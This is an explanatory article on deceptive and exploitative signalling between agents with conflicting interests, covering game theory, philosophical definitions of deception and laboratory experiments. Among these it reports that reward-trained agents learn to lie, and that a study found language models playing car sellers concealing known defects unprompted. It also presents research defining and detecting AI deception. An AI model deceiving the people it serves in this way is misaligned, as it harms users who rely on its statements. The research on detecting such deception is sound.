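# Deceptive and exploitative signals between agents with conflicting goals

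## Signals, receivers and conflicts of interest

A signal is anything an agent emits that can change what another agent does. Examples include a bird's alarm call, a dealer's description of a used car and a string of symbols that one computer program sends to another. Signals matter most when the receiver cannot see what the sender sees, and that dependence leaves room for abuse. If the two agents want different things, the sender can shape the signal to draw out an action that harms the receiver. A signal can also harm the sender by revealing something the sender would have done better to hide. In this field, an agent "wants" an outcome only in the sense that the outcome gives it a higher payoff, such as more money, more offspring or a higher number in a training program.

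### The sender-receiver game

Much of the theory uses, or translates easily into, a small model that the philosopher David Lewis published in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention, and he began with cases far simpler than language. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe the model's parts. A sender observes the state of the world but can respond only by emitting a signal. A receiver observes only the signal, then acts. The state and the action together determine each agent's payoff. The sender's rule maps states to signals, and the receiver's rule maps signals to actions.

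Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea, and Revere prepares the defences to match. Two lanterns have no natural connection with the sea, so the code would work just as well if both men swapped the meanings. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms (2008) notes that the same is true of the general model, where any reshuffling of the signals in a working code yields another working code.

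A code stays in place because it forms an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by departing alone. When the signals are messages, *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) divides this condition into three requirements. Every message the sender uses must be its best choice given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's response must be its best action given what it believes after the message. Those beliefs must follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' theorem, so a receiver in equilibrium knows how often the sender lies, even though it cannot tell which messages are lies.

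Lewis considered only cases where common interest "predominates". He knew that people lie, and remarked in *Convention* that someone who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but violating its convention.

### A seller and a buyer

The interests of a seller and a buyer can conflict. Suppose a seller has one item, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and only the seller knows which. The seller gains 1 from any sale. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good item and loses 2 from buying a bad one. If there is no sale, both get nothing.

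| | Buyer buys | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Item is good | seller 1, buyer 1 | seller 0, buyer 0 |
| Item is bad | seller 1, buyer −2 | seller 0, buyer 0 |

If the buyer believes the item is good with probability p, buying is worth p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, on average. This is positive only if p exceeds 2/3. With no information, p is 1/2, so buying loses half a unit on average and the buyer should refuse.

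The seller can talk, however. Suppose it always calls a good item "good" and calls a bad item "good" with probability q. Half of all items are then truthfully called "good", and a further q/2 are falsely called "good". After hearing "good", the buyer should therefore believe the item is good with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q), which is above 2/3 as long as q is below 1/2. The next table shows the gains when the buyer purchases every item the seller calls "good", averaged over all items, sold or unsold.

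| q | Chance of "good" being true | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

A buyer can therefore tolerate some lying and still profit from listening, but nothing limits q. When a trusting buyer is offered a bad item, saying "bad" earns the seller 0 and saying "good" earns it 1, whatever it said last time. A seller free to say anything therefore sets q = 1. It then calls every item "good", so the buyer's estimate returns to 1/2 and the buyer stops listening. Both end with nothing, although honest talk would have given each of them half a unit per item.

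A cleverer code would not help. If one message led to more sales than another, the seller would send only that one, so all the messages in use must lead to a sale equally often. For any sales to happen, the buyer's estimate would therefore have to reach 2/3 after every message. But the estimates must average out to the starting figure of 1/2, so there can be no sales.

Economists call messages like the seller's cheap talk because they bind nobody, cannot be checked and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter, because people respond to them and the responses affect payoffs. In their example, an employer must choose between giving a worker, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be bored in the easy job when she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding one when she is not, she tells the employer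 her true ability, and the employer believes her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, her claim conveys nothing about her ability. The seller is in this second position. Farrell and Rabin therefore ask whether a sender wants the receiver to believe a claim only when it is true.

Babbling, in which signals carry no information and the receiver ignores them, is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. The sender gains nothing by choosing signals carefully for a receiver who ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to uninformative signals. This holds even when the two sides agree completely. Farrell and Rabin regard that as absurd among people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Agents that begin without a language have no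 such starting point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts a training run that ends with an unused channel as having converged correctly to one of the game's equilibria. An unused channel is therefore weak evidence of conflict, since babbling follows from the payoffs in the seller's game but may arise by chance in others.

Farrell and Rabin themselves note that people do not seem to lie, or to question each other's statements, as much as game theory suggests they should. Real sellers may therefore be less ruthless than the one who sets q = 1.

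### Common, partly conflicting and opposed interests

Small changes to the seller's payoffs produce the whole range of cases. Suppose a bad item hurts the seller as well as the buyer, so that the seller loses 2 on each one sold. Their interests are now common, because the seller wants a sale exactly when the buyer does. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and the buyer learns everything the seller knows.

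Suppose instead that the seller gains whatever the buyer loses, so that selling a bad item earns it 2 and selling a good one costs it 1. The seller would like to call good items "bad" and bad items "good", but a buyer who knew this would reverse every message and profit. The buyer can use any dependable link between message and item against the seller. Silence is therefore safer for the seller, whose position Planer and Godfrey-Smith compare to that of a suspect warned by the police that anything they say may count against them. Wolitzky notes that in every equilibrium of a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, both sides get the same payoffs as they would from babbling.

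The original seller falls between these two, since it agrees with the buyer about good items but disagrees about bad ones. Such partial conflicts are common. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* lists chicks begging for food, job applications, company valuations and dating sites, where the sender may want to exaggerate slightly.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, measure the degree of agreement between sender and receiver. For each state of the world, they compare how the two rank the possible actions and count the pairs of actions on which the rankings disagree. They then rescale the average so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the rankings are reversed in every state. Seller and buyer would score 1/2.

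That is a middling score for a game in which talk achieves nothing, and their second measure, contingency of payoff, explains why. It measures how far an agent's ranking of actions changes with the state. The buyer's ranking reverses between a good item and a bad one, but the seller's stays the same, so the seller's messages cannot reflect any difference in its preferences. Wolitzky gives the exact condition for full honesty in games where the receiver has a single best action in each state. The sender must not, in any state, prefer the action that the receiver would take in another state. A seller with a bad item prefers the buyer's response to a good one, so full honesty fails.

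If what the sender wants depends on the facts, some information can still get through despite a conflict of interest, though it becomes coarser as the conflict grows. Crawford and Sobel (1982) first worked this out in *Strategic Information Transmission*, for a sender who reports only the range in which a quantity lies.

### Entropy and mutual information

To compare cases like these one needs a measure of how much a signal conveys, and researchers borrow it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

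H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A receiver's interpretation of a signal is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action after receiving that signal. The entropy of these probabilities can be called "interpretation entropy", though this is not an established term. It is low when the receiver responds with confidence and high when it wavers. With two possible actions, it ranges from 0 bits when the response is certain to 1 bit when both actions are equally likely, as in a fair coin toss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97 bits. Some simulations reward senders for lowering interpretation entropy.

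A receiver can be confident without having learned anything from the signal. For example, a buyer who refuses every item, whatever the seller says, has an interpretation entropy of zero.

Mutual information measures how much a signal reduces, on average, the receiver's uncertainty about what the sender privately knows. Before the seller speaks, the buyer faces 1 bit of uncertainty. If q = 0, the message removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If q = 1/2, the seller says "good" three times in four, which leaves the buyer with odds of two to one, an entropy of 0.92 bits. In the remaining quarter of cases the seller says "bad", which leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.69 bits, and the mutual information is 0.31 bits. If q = 1, the mutual information is zero.

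*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) applies the same idea to individual messages. A signal carries information if it changes the probabilities of the states, whether or not anyone uses that information. Suppose the seller's remarks hint faintly at quality, so that the chance of a good item is 0.6 after one remark and 0.4 after another. The buyer refuses either way, so the seller gains nothing by changing its remarks. The pair are in equilibrium, and the remarks carry about 0.03 bits of information that have no effect on the buyer's choice. For this reason, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measure the mutual information between states and the receiver's actions, which can be above zero only if the sender supplies information and the receiver acts on it. Work on learning agents uses two similar checks, which *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning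 Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) calls positive signalling (the messages reflect what the sender knows) and positive listening (the messages change what the receiver does).

### Learning from reward

Lewis assumed rational agents with many beliefs about each other. Later work dropped that assumption, because any process that keeps successful behaviour and discards the rest can also shape signals. Reinforcement learning is the process of this kind most used with artificial agents. The agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. It acts and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely in that situation.

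Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020), in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, describe one of the simplest procedures, Roth-Erev learning. For each situation, the agent keeps a count for each possible choice, picks each choice with probability proportional to its count, and adds to that count when the choice succeeds. If the seller uses this procedure, it might start with a count of 1 for calling a bad item "good" and 1 for calling it "bad", so it says each half the time. As long as the buyer trusts the word "good", saying it brings a sale and adds 1 to its count, while saying "bad" adds nothing. After eight such sales the counts are 9 and 1, and the seller calls bad items "good" nine times in ten. The seller learns to do this without anyone programming it to lie, because the counts depend only on sales and not on whether the word is true.

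The buyer also learns. Under the rule that Lazaridou and Baroni describe for neural networks, rewarded actions gain weight and the others lose it. Once the seller's q passes 1/2, the buyer's purchases lose money on average, so its trust should decline. Predicting where a pair of learners will end up is harder than finding the equilibria. Skyrms shows that even with identical payoffs, a population can settle into ignoring signals if one state is much more probable than the other, because always acting as if that state held works well enough.

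Unlike these learners, language models start with words that already have meanings, but the incentive to deceive still affects them. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tested models in several roles where deception would help them, including a car seller with a private list of defects answering a buyer's questions. No prompt asked for deception, and the researchers labelled a reply deceptive if it concealed or played down a known fault. They deliberately collected equal numbers of deceptive and honest runs, 2,500 of each per model, so the results show that unprompted deception occurs, but not how often.

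## When a signal counts as deceptive or exploitative

Calling a bad item "good" looks like deception because the English word already had a meaning. Signals in a sender-receiver game get their meaning only from how senders use them. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the resulting puzzle with a speaker who teaches a child the word "dog" by pointing at a dog four-fifths of the time and at a tree one-fifth of the time. The child might conclude that "dog" means dog and the speaker lies one time in five, or that "dog" means tree and the speaker lies four times in five. But "dog" might also mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", in which case the speaker never lies. If a signal means only what it statistically indicates, this last reading is correct and no signal can be false.

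### Signals that mislead and pay

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, find this too narrow. A big bet in poker can make an opponent fold without convincing him that the hand is strong, and a firefly can lure prey without having any intentions about what the prey believes. To cover such cases, Brian Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* defines deception by changes in probability and benefit to the sender instead of false belief and intention. On his definition, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. The signal is deceptive if the sender uses such misinformation systematically, and this leaves the sender better off and the receiver worse off than if the receiver had known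 the state.

In the child's case, if dogs and trees were equally likely beforehand, saying "dog" while pointing at a tree lowers the child's probability of a tree from 0.5 to 0.2. This new estimate is right on average, because four in five uses of "dog" refer to dogs, but in this instance it is further from the truth. Whether the speaker also deceives the child depends on who gains.

Skyrms illustrated the definition with a game that Fallis and Lewis retell as a story about mating. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3, and only she knows which. She sends a signal, and the male then chooses where they meet. The table lists her payoff first, then his.

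| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. After the shared signal, the male expects a payoff of 8 from the beach and 5 from land or water, so he chooses the beach. This is an equilibrium. An amphibious female's signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, so it carries misinformation. She gets 10 and the male gets 8, whereas she would have got 2 and he would have got 10 had he known her type, so she has deceived him by Skyrms's definition.

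Fallis and Lewis disagree, and compare the signal to a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a player lifts one cup and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even for the cup that is empty, but the player has only learned something true. The shared signal does the same by ruling out an aquatic female. Fallis and Lewis regard this as withholding information rather than deceiving.

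Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Suppose terrestrial females send signal A seven times in nine and signal B otherwise, while amphibious females do the reverse. An amphibious female who sends A lowers the probability of her own type from 1/3 to 2/9 and raises that of the terrestrial type to 7/9. Fallis and Lewis count this as deception. It is an odd choice of example, however, because the male goes to the beach after either signal, just as he did when both types sent the same one. Both sides get the same payoffs as under the arrangement that Fallis and Lewis do not consider deceptive.

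They also leave open how to measure accuracy, and the choice can matter. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the actual state, whereas the Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all states. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a case where the two rules disagree. Of 100 people, 49 are good and truthful, 49 are evil and truthful, and 2 are evil liars. When one of the liars claims to be good, the probability of "evil liar" rises from 2% to about 4%, so by the logarithmic rule the listener is better informed. But the probability of "good" rises from 49% to 96%, and the Brier error grows from 1.44 to 1.85. The Brier rule surely gives the better answer here, since the listener is about to trust the wrong person.

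Fallis and Lewis's other amendment is that the sender's benefit must explain why it keeps using the signal. Skyrms instead compares the sender's payoff with what it would earn if the receiver knew the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, against 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but an uninformative signal would earn 12. Selection would eliminate the misleading signal, so it may be a mere mistake. Skyrms's comparison can also miss deception. In another game, an amphibious female would earn 10 if the male knew her type, but she has no signal of her own. She earns 5 by passing for terrestrial and 2 by sending the honest signal, so she has every reason to mislead him. Skyrms's definition excludes this case because 5 is less than 10. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver suffer, since a white lie deceives without harming anyone.

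### Mimics and false content

Mimicry is harder for the accuracy test. Suppose a male firefly enters an area that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise, and that only mates flash. When a predator first copies the flash, the male becomes wrongly certain that he has found a mate. Over generations, though, males adapt to the mimics, and the flash comes to indicate a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then raises the probability of the truth, that a predator is present, from 1/6 to 1/3. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that such a mimic is sneaky but not deceptive. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead.

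Several other authors have tried to give signals a meaning that a sender can violate. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett derive this meaning from the part of the game in which the two sides share an interest. Males and potential mates both gain when the flash brings them together, so it means "mate here", and the predator's flash is false. By the same reasoning, a seller's "good" means good because the seller's and buyer's interests align when the item is good. Shea and colleagues similarly tie content to the consequences that stabilise signalling.

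Peter Godfrey-Smith instead judges a use by what would happen if it became more common. Using the word "dog" to point at dogs more often would strengthen the word, while using it to point at trees more often would eventually ruin it, so the second use is deceptive. Fallis and Lewis object with the example of their skewed mating signals, where an amphibious female could send A every time and the male would still go to the beach, so a misleading use need not undermine the signal.

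In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) doubt that payoffs and probabilities can define deception at all. They define a deceptive trait as one whose function is to produce a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something that would normally produce the same representation truthfully. They point out that even a true statement can deceive. For example, someone who knows that a listener distrusts him can say that a road is dangerous, believing that it is, so that the listener will think it safe. Their definition handles this case better than a test of whether the signal itself is true, but it needs a theory of what simple receivers represent, which is also disputed.

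### Fair bargains that contain misleading signals

Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation* (2019), objects to judging signals one at a time. He starts from Shannon's model of communication, in which an encoder turns a source into signals and a decoder turns the signals into an output. Likewise, a sender and a receiver together turn states into actions. The probabilities of each action in each state make up their joint code, and the mutual information between states and actions is the code's rate. The channel's capacity must be at least as high as this rate.

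Engineers judge a code by its distortion, a number for how bad it is to get a given output from a given input. In a game the payoffs supply this number. If pᵢⱼ is an agent's payoff when the receiver takes action j in state i, the distortion for that agent is

dᵢⱼ = (p_max − pᵢⱼ) / (p_max − p_min)

where p_max and p_min are its highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The best outcome has distortion 0 and the worst has distortion 1. Because sender and receiver have different payoffs, there are two measures of distortion. For any pair of targets, one can look for the code with the lowest rate that meets both, much as an engineer might design one channel for two customers. The answer depends only on the payoffs and the probabilities of the states, so it shows which bargains are open before either side has picked a strategy.

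In the mating game, the shared signal gives the female an average distortion of 0 and the male 0.133. If he always learns enough to pick his favourite place, her distortion is 0.533 and his is 0. Both codes have a rate of 0.92 bits. The best attainable compromises lie on the straight line between these two outcomes. At its midpoint (0.267 for her and 0.067 for him), each side has half the distortion it would have under the code the other prefers. The options, converted back into payoffs, are as follows.

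| Arrangement | Female's average | Male's average |
|---|---|---|
| No signals (he always chooses water) | 4.00 | 6.67 |
| Best for the male | 4.67 | 10.00 |
| Midpoint | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best for the female | 10.00 | 8.67 |

Martínez reaches the midpoint with three signals, for land, water and beach, and the male goes to whichever place is signalled. Terrestrial females send "beach" with probability 0.7 and "land" otherwise. Amphibious females send "beach" with probability 0.3 and "water" otherwise, and aquatic females always send "water". After "beach", the male's probabilities are 0.7 for terrestrial, 0.3 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic. An amphibious female who sends it lowers the probability of her own type from 0.33 to 0.3, and she gets 10 instead of 2 while he gets 8 instead of 10. Her signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition, and Martínez checks that it also reduces accuracy by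 the logarithmic and Brier rules, yet a team asked to serve both sides equally could have designed this code.

One reply is that the skew is unnecessary. Suppose terrestrial females send "land" and "beach" half the time each, amphibious females send "water" and "beach" half the time each, and aquatic females send a fourth signal. The average payoffs are again 7.33 and 9.33, but "beach" now only rules out an aquatic female, so under Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test nobody is misled. The amphibious female is still deceptive under Skyrms's definition. Martínez's objection is therefore stronger against the original definition than against the amended one.

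A different doubt concerns stability, since Martínez grants that none of the fairer compromises is an equilibrium. A terrestrial female who sends "land" gets 2 and could get 10 by sending "beach", so the midpoint would hold only if females could bind themselves to it. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* also notes this instability, but maintains that signals shaped to reflect what matters for the receiver's decision still differ from signals shaped to control that decision.

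Martínez's stronger point is that the same charge can be made against the male. The arrangement that is best for him is also an equilibrium, in which he never agrees to the beach whatever she signals. If she manipulates him by withholding information in the equilibrium she prefers, then he manipulates her by withholding an action in the one he prefers. But both agents do better in either equilibrium than they would with no communication, so by that baseline neither manipulates the other. Some experiments with learning agents use this baseline and count communication as manipulative only when it leaves one side worse off than silence would.

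### The sender's aims and the listener's losses

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues reintroduced intention in a form that applies to software, defining it by what an agent would do if circumstances were different. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) state the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* and work through a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. The opponent sees only that choice, then decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or not attacking a strong one.

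In equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because the opponent would attack. The definition has three conditions.

- The opponent falsely believes that the defender is strong. An agent believes something, in this sense, if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false.
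- The defender intends the opponent to hold off. If the opponent were certain to hold off anyway, a weak defender would retreat and collect 3.
- The defender does not itself believe that it is strong.

All three conditions hold whenever the defender is weak, so a weak defender deceives the opponent. It does not under Skyrms's definition or the accuracy test, because every defender defends, and seeing one defend leaves the opponent's estimate unchanged at 0.9. But the weak defender maintains a false belief the opponent already had, and Artiga and Paternotte also think this should count as deception. The verdicts reverse in the mating game. A male who goes to the beach is not acting as though he had observed a terrestrial female, because he would then have chosen land. He has no false belief about her type, so on the causal definition she does not deceive him, even with skewed signals.

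*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an earlier definition that requires neither beliefs nor intentions. Roughly, a sender has an incentive to deceive if it influences the receiver's action, if that influence would vanish once the receiver could observe the fact in question, and the receiver would then act differently. This covers lies of omission and cases where the sender blocks access to information that it lacks itself. The shared mating signal also qualifies. Ward and colleagues defend this breadth for safety-critical uses, where a high standard of truthfulness may justify some false alarms.

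Abdulhai et al. (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception by its effect on the listener. They argue that the truth of individual statements is a poor guide to deception, because no speaker can mention everything, true statements can mislead, and a false statement can bring a badly informed listener closer to the truth. They measure the effect as regret, which is the reward the listener would have got by acting on its prior beliefs minus the reward it gets after hearing the speaker. The speaker counts as deceptive if regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can be success at the listener's task, the accuracy of its beliefs, or a mixture of the two.

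To compare regret with ordinary judgement, they asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was in short exchanges about a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. Each person rated ten exchanges of each kind, for a total of 1,500 ratings. The table shows each measure's correlation with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4's ratings |
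|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret correlated with the ratings more strongly than task regret did in every setting, which supports Fallis and Lewis's decision not to require harm. The combined measure's advantage is weaker evidence, because its weights came from a regression. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the nutrition ratings, so the measure misses much of what people call deceptive. Regret does not measure the speaker's aims, so an honest speaker who is misunderstood can score as badly as a liar.

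### When the receiver exploits the sender

All these definitions treat the sender as the possible deceiver or exploiter. So did Richard Dawkins and John Krebs in 1978, when they described communication as "a means by which one animal makes use of another animal's muscle power". Their second essay, in 1984, gave equal weight to the receiver's role, which they called mind-reading. An animal can often predict what another will do from small signs that precede the act, and its response to those signs gives a manipulative sender something to exploit. If a dog bares its teeth before biting, a rival that notices can retreat in time. Once rivals retreat at the sight of bared teeth, a dog can gain by baring them even when it has no intention of biting.

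Krebs and Dawkins expected that when interests conflict, manipulative senders and sceptical receivers would drive each other to evolve signals that take more effort to produce. Where the receiver gains by responding, they expected signals to become as faint and effortless as detection allows, like conspiratorial whispers.

Biologists use a separate term for signalling that harms the sender. Oxford University Press' *Principles of Communication*, a textbook summary, classes signalling as deceitful when it harms the receiver, and as eavesdropping when it benefits the receiver and harms the sender. A trusting buyer loses money when the seller calls everything "good", and where their interests are fully opposed, the seller loses when its remarks reliably reveal quality. The seller's loss involves no false statement, so it can be identified by comparing both sides' payoffs with and without the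 signal, but not by a definition of deception.

### What the definitions leave to measurement

The next table shows where four of the definitions disagree by applying them to single occasions from the games above. It assumes that the male firefly would have stayed away without the flash, and it uses Fallis and Lewis's original accuracy test.

| Is it deception? | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Ward's causal definition | Task regret |
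|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibious female sends the shared signal | yes | no | no | yes |
| Amphibious female sends skewed signal A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Predator flashes at males adapted to mimics | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Weak defender defends | no | no | yes | no |

These columns differ because they record different things, so further argument about the word "deception" won't reconcile them. The result also depends on the period of comparison. When the female is amphibious, the shared signal leaves the male 2 worse off, because without it he would have chosen water. Averaged over all females, the same code leaves him 2 better off than silence. A claim that agents deceive each other therefore has to specify a baseline and a period before anyone can test it.

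The tests also require different data. A record of states and signals is enough to estimate whether a signal misleads, but calculating regret requires the receiver's prior beliefs and rewards, and a comparison with silence requires a run with the channel closed. Intention is the hardest to test, because the experimenter has to find out what the sender would have done if the receiver's response had been fixed. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible setting of their small games for deception. They expect this to be intractable for larger problems and suggest sampling the settings instead.

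## Game theory and laboratory tests of talk under conflict

The seller wants a sale whatever the quality of the item. Many senders have a milder conflict with the receiver, because what they want depends on the facts but is always somewhat more than the receiver wants. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, gives the comic example of a fifteenth-century archbishop who urges Henry VI to endow a college with "really, really" liberal funds. Both men want the college's prayers to release souls from Purgatory, but the archbishop also wants sinecures for his nephews, so the king must guess how much he is exaggerating.

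### Why the sender can report only a range

The simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's model has a state x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees x and sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver loses (y − x)² and the sender loses (y − x − b)², where b is the sender's bias, so the receiver wants y to equal x and the sender wants it to equal x + b. Because losses are squared, the receiver's best action is the average of the states that lead to the message it heard.

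Suppose the sender reports x exactly and the receiver believes it. A sender who sees 0.5 would then gain by reporting 0.5 + b. If the receiver expects this and subtracts b, the sender gains by adding 2b, and so on. No agreed discount removes the incentive to exaggerate, because any code that identifies every state has a message that makes the receiver choose x + b, and a sender who sees x prefers that message to the one for x.

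Let y₁ and y₂ be neighbouring actions that the receiver might choose in equilibrium, with y₂ the higher. The sender switches from prompting y₁ to prompting y₂ at the state where x + b lies halfway between them, which is (y₁ + y₂)/2 − b. Every state that leads to y₁ lies at or below this point, and y₁ is the average of those states, so y₁ can't exceed it either. The gap y₂ − y₁ is therefore at least 2b. Only a limited number of actions fit between 0 and 1 at that spacing, so the receiver must take each one across a range of states, and the sender can report only the range.

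The same indifference fixes the widths. Suppose a range of width w meets a higher range of width v at the state a. The receiver's two actions are then a − w/2 and a + v/2, whose midpoint is a + (v − w)/4. The sender at a wants a + b, so it is indifferent only if v = w + 4b. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. The extra width keeps a sender just below the boundary honest, because the higher message would push the action too far even for its taste. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the interval when Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since w must be positive, N ranges are possible only if

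2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The ranges run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the receiver's actions are their midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When the state is 0.3, the sender wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both actions, so it is indifferent between them, as required. The receiver's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, under babbling. The message carries about 0.88 bits of information about the state.

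The next table gives the results for other biases, using the greatest possible number of ranges each time.

| Bias b | Ranges | Where they meet | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.0065 | 0.0069 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
| 0.25 | 1 | no boundary | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

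Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under assumptions more general than uniform states and squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem stands. Under further conditions, before the sender learns the state, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most ranges. After learning the state, the sender may prefer a different equilibrium. At x = 0.4 and b = 0.1, for example, it would rather babble, since the receiver would then choose 0.5, which is what the sender wants.

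### What the bias costs each side

A rational receiver's errors cancel out on average, because after either message in the example its action equals the average of the states behind that message. Its average action over all states is 0.5, the same as under complete honesty, so the sender's bias doesn't shift the average outcome upwards. But both sides lose precision. If the sender always told the exact truth, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender would lose b², or 0.01. In equilibrium, the receiver loses 0.031 and the sender loses 0.041. The sender would therefore gain if it could bind itself to honesty in advance.

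Individual cases can look more exploitative. At x = 0.55, the receiver chooses 0.65, which is ideal for the sender and 0.1 too high for the receiver. The sender does better than it would if the receiver knew the state when x is below 0.15 or between 0.45 and 0.65, which is 35% of the time, and worse otherwise. Those 35% of cases would count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition, even though the receiver's ignorance leaves the sender worse off when averaged over all states.

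These results assume that the receiver knows the sender's bias and strategy. A receiver that underestimates the bias, or how much the sender exaggerates, will discount the sender's messages too little, and the sender can then exploit it.

### Students who tell and believe too much

Cai and Wang tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), the working version of a 2006 article. A computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. If s is the secret number, a the receiver's choice and d the sender's bias, the receiver earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4. Both players could see all the payoffs, no pair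 met twice, and the points were worth money.

Because the secret numbers lie 2 apart, complete honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 1. At a bias of 1.2, the sender can at most separate 1 and 3 from the rest in equilibrium. At 2, it can separate only the 1, and at 4 the only equilibrium is babbling. The table lists the correlations in the most informative equilibrium, followed by those Cai and Wang observed.

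| Bias | Rounds | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, every correlation falls as the bias grows. But at biases above 1, messages matched the truth more closely than equilibrium allows, and receivers followed them more closely too. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication, and it did not always help the receiver. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the final column is below the theoretical figure.

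The results for a bias of 4 show where receivers went wrong.

| Message | Rounds | Average secret number | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.76 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.25 | 4.29 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.07 | 4.79 |
| 9 | 332 | 5.96 | 6.61 |

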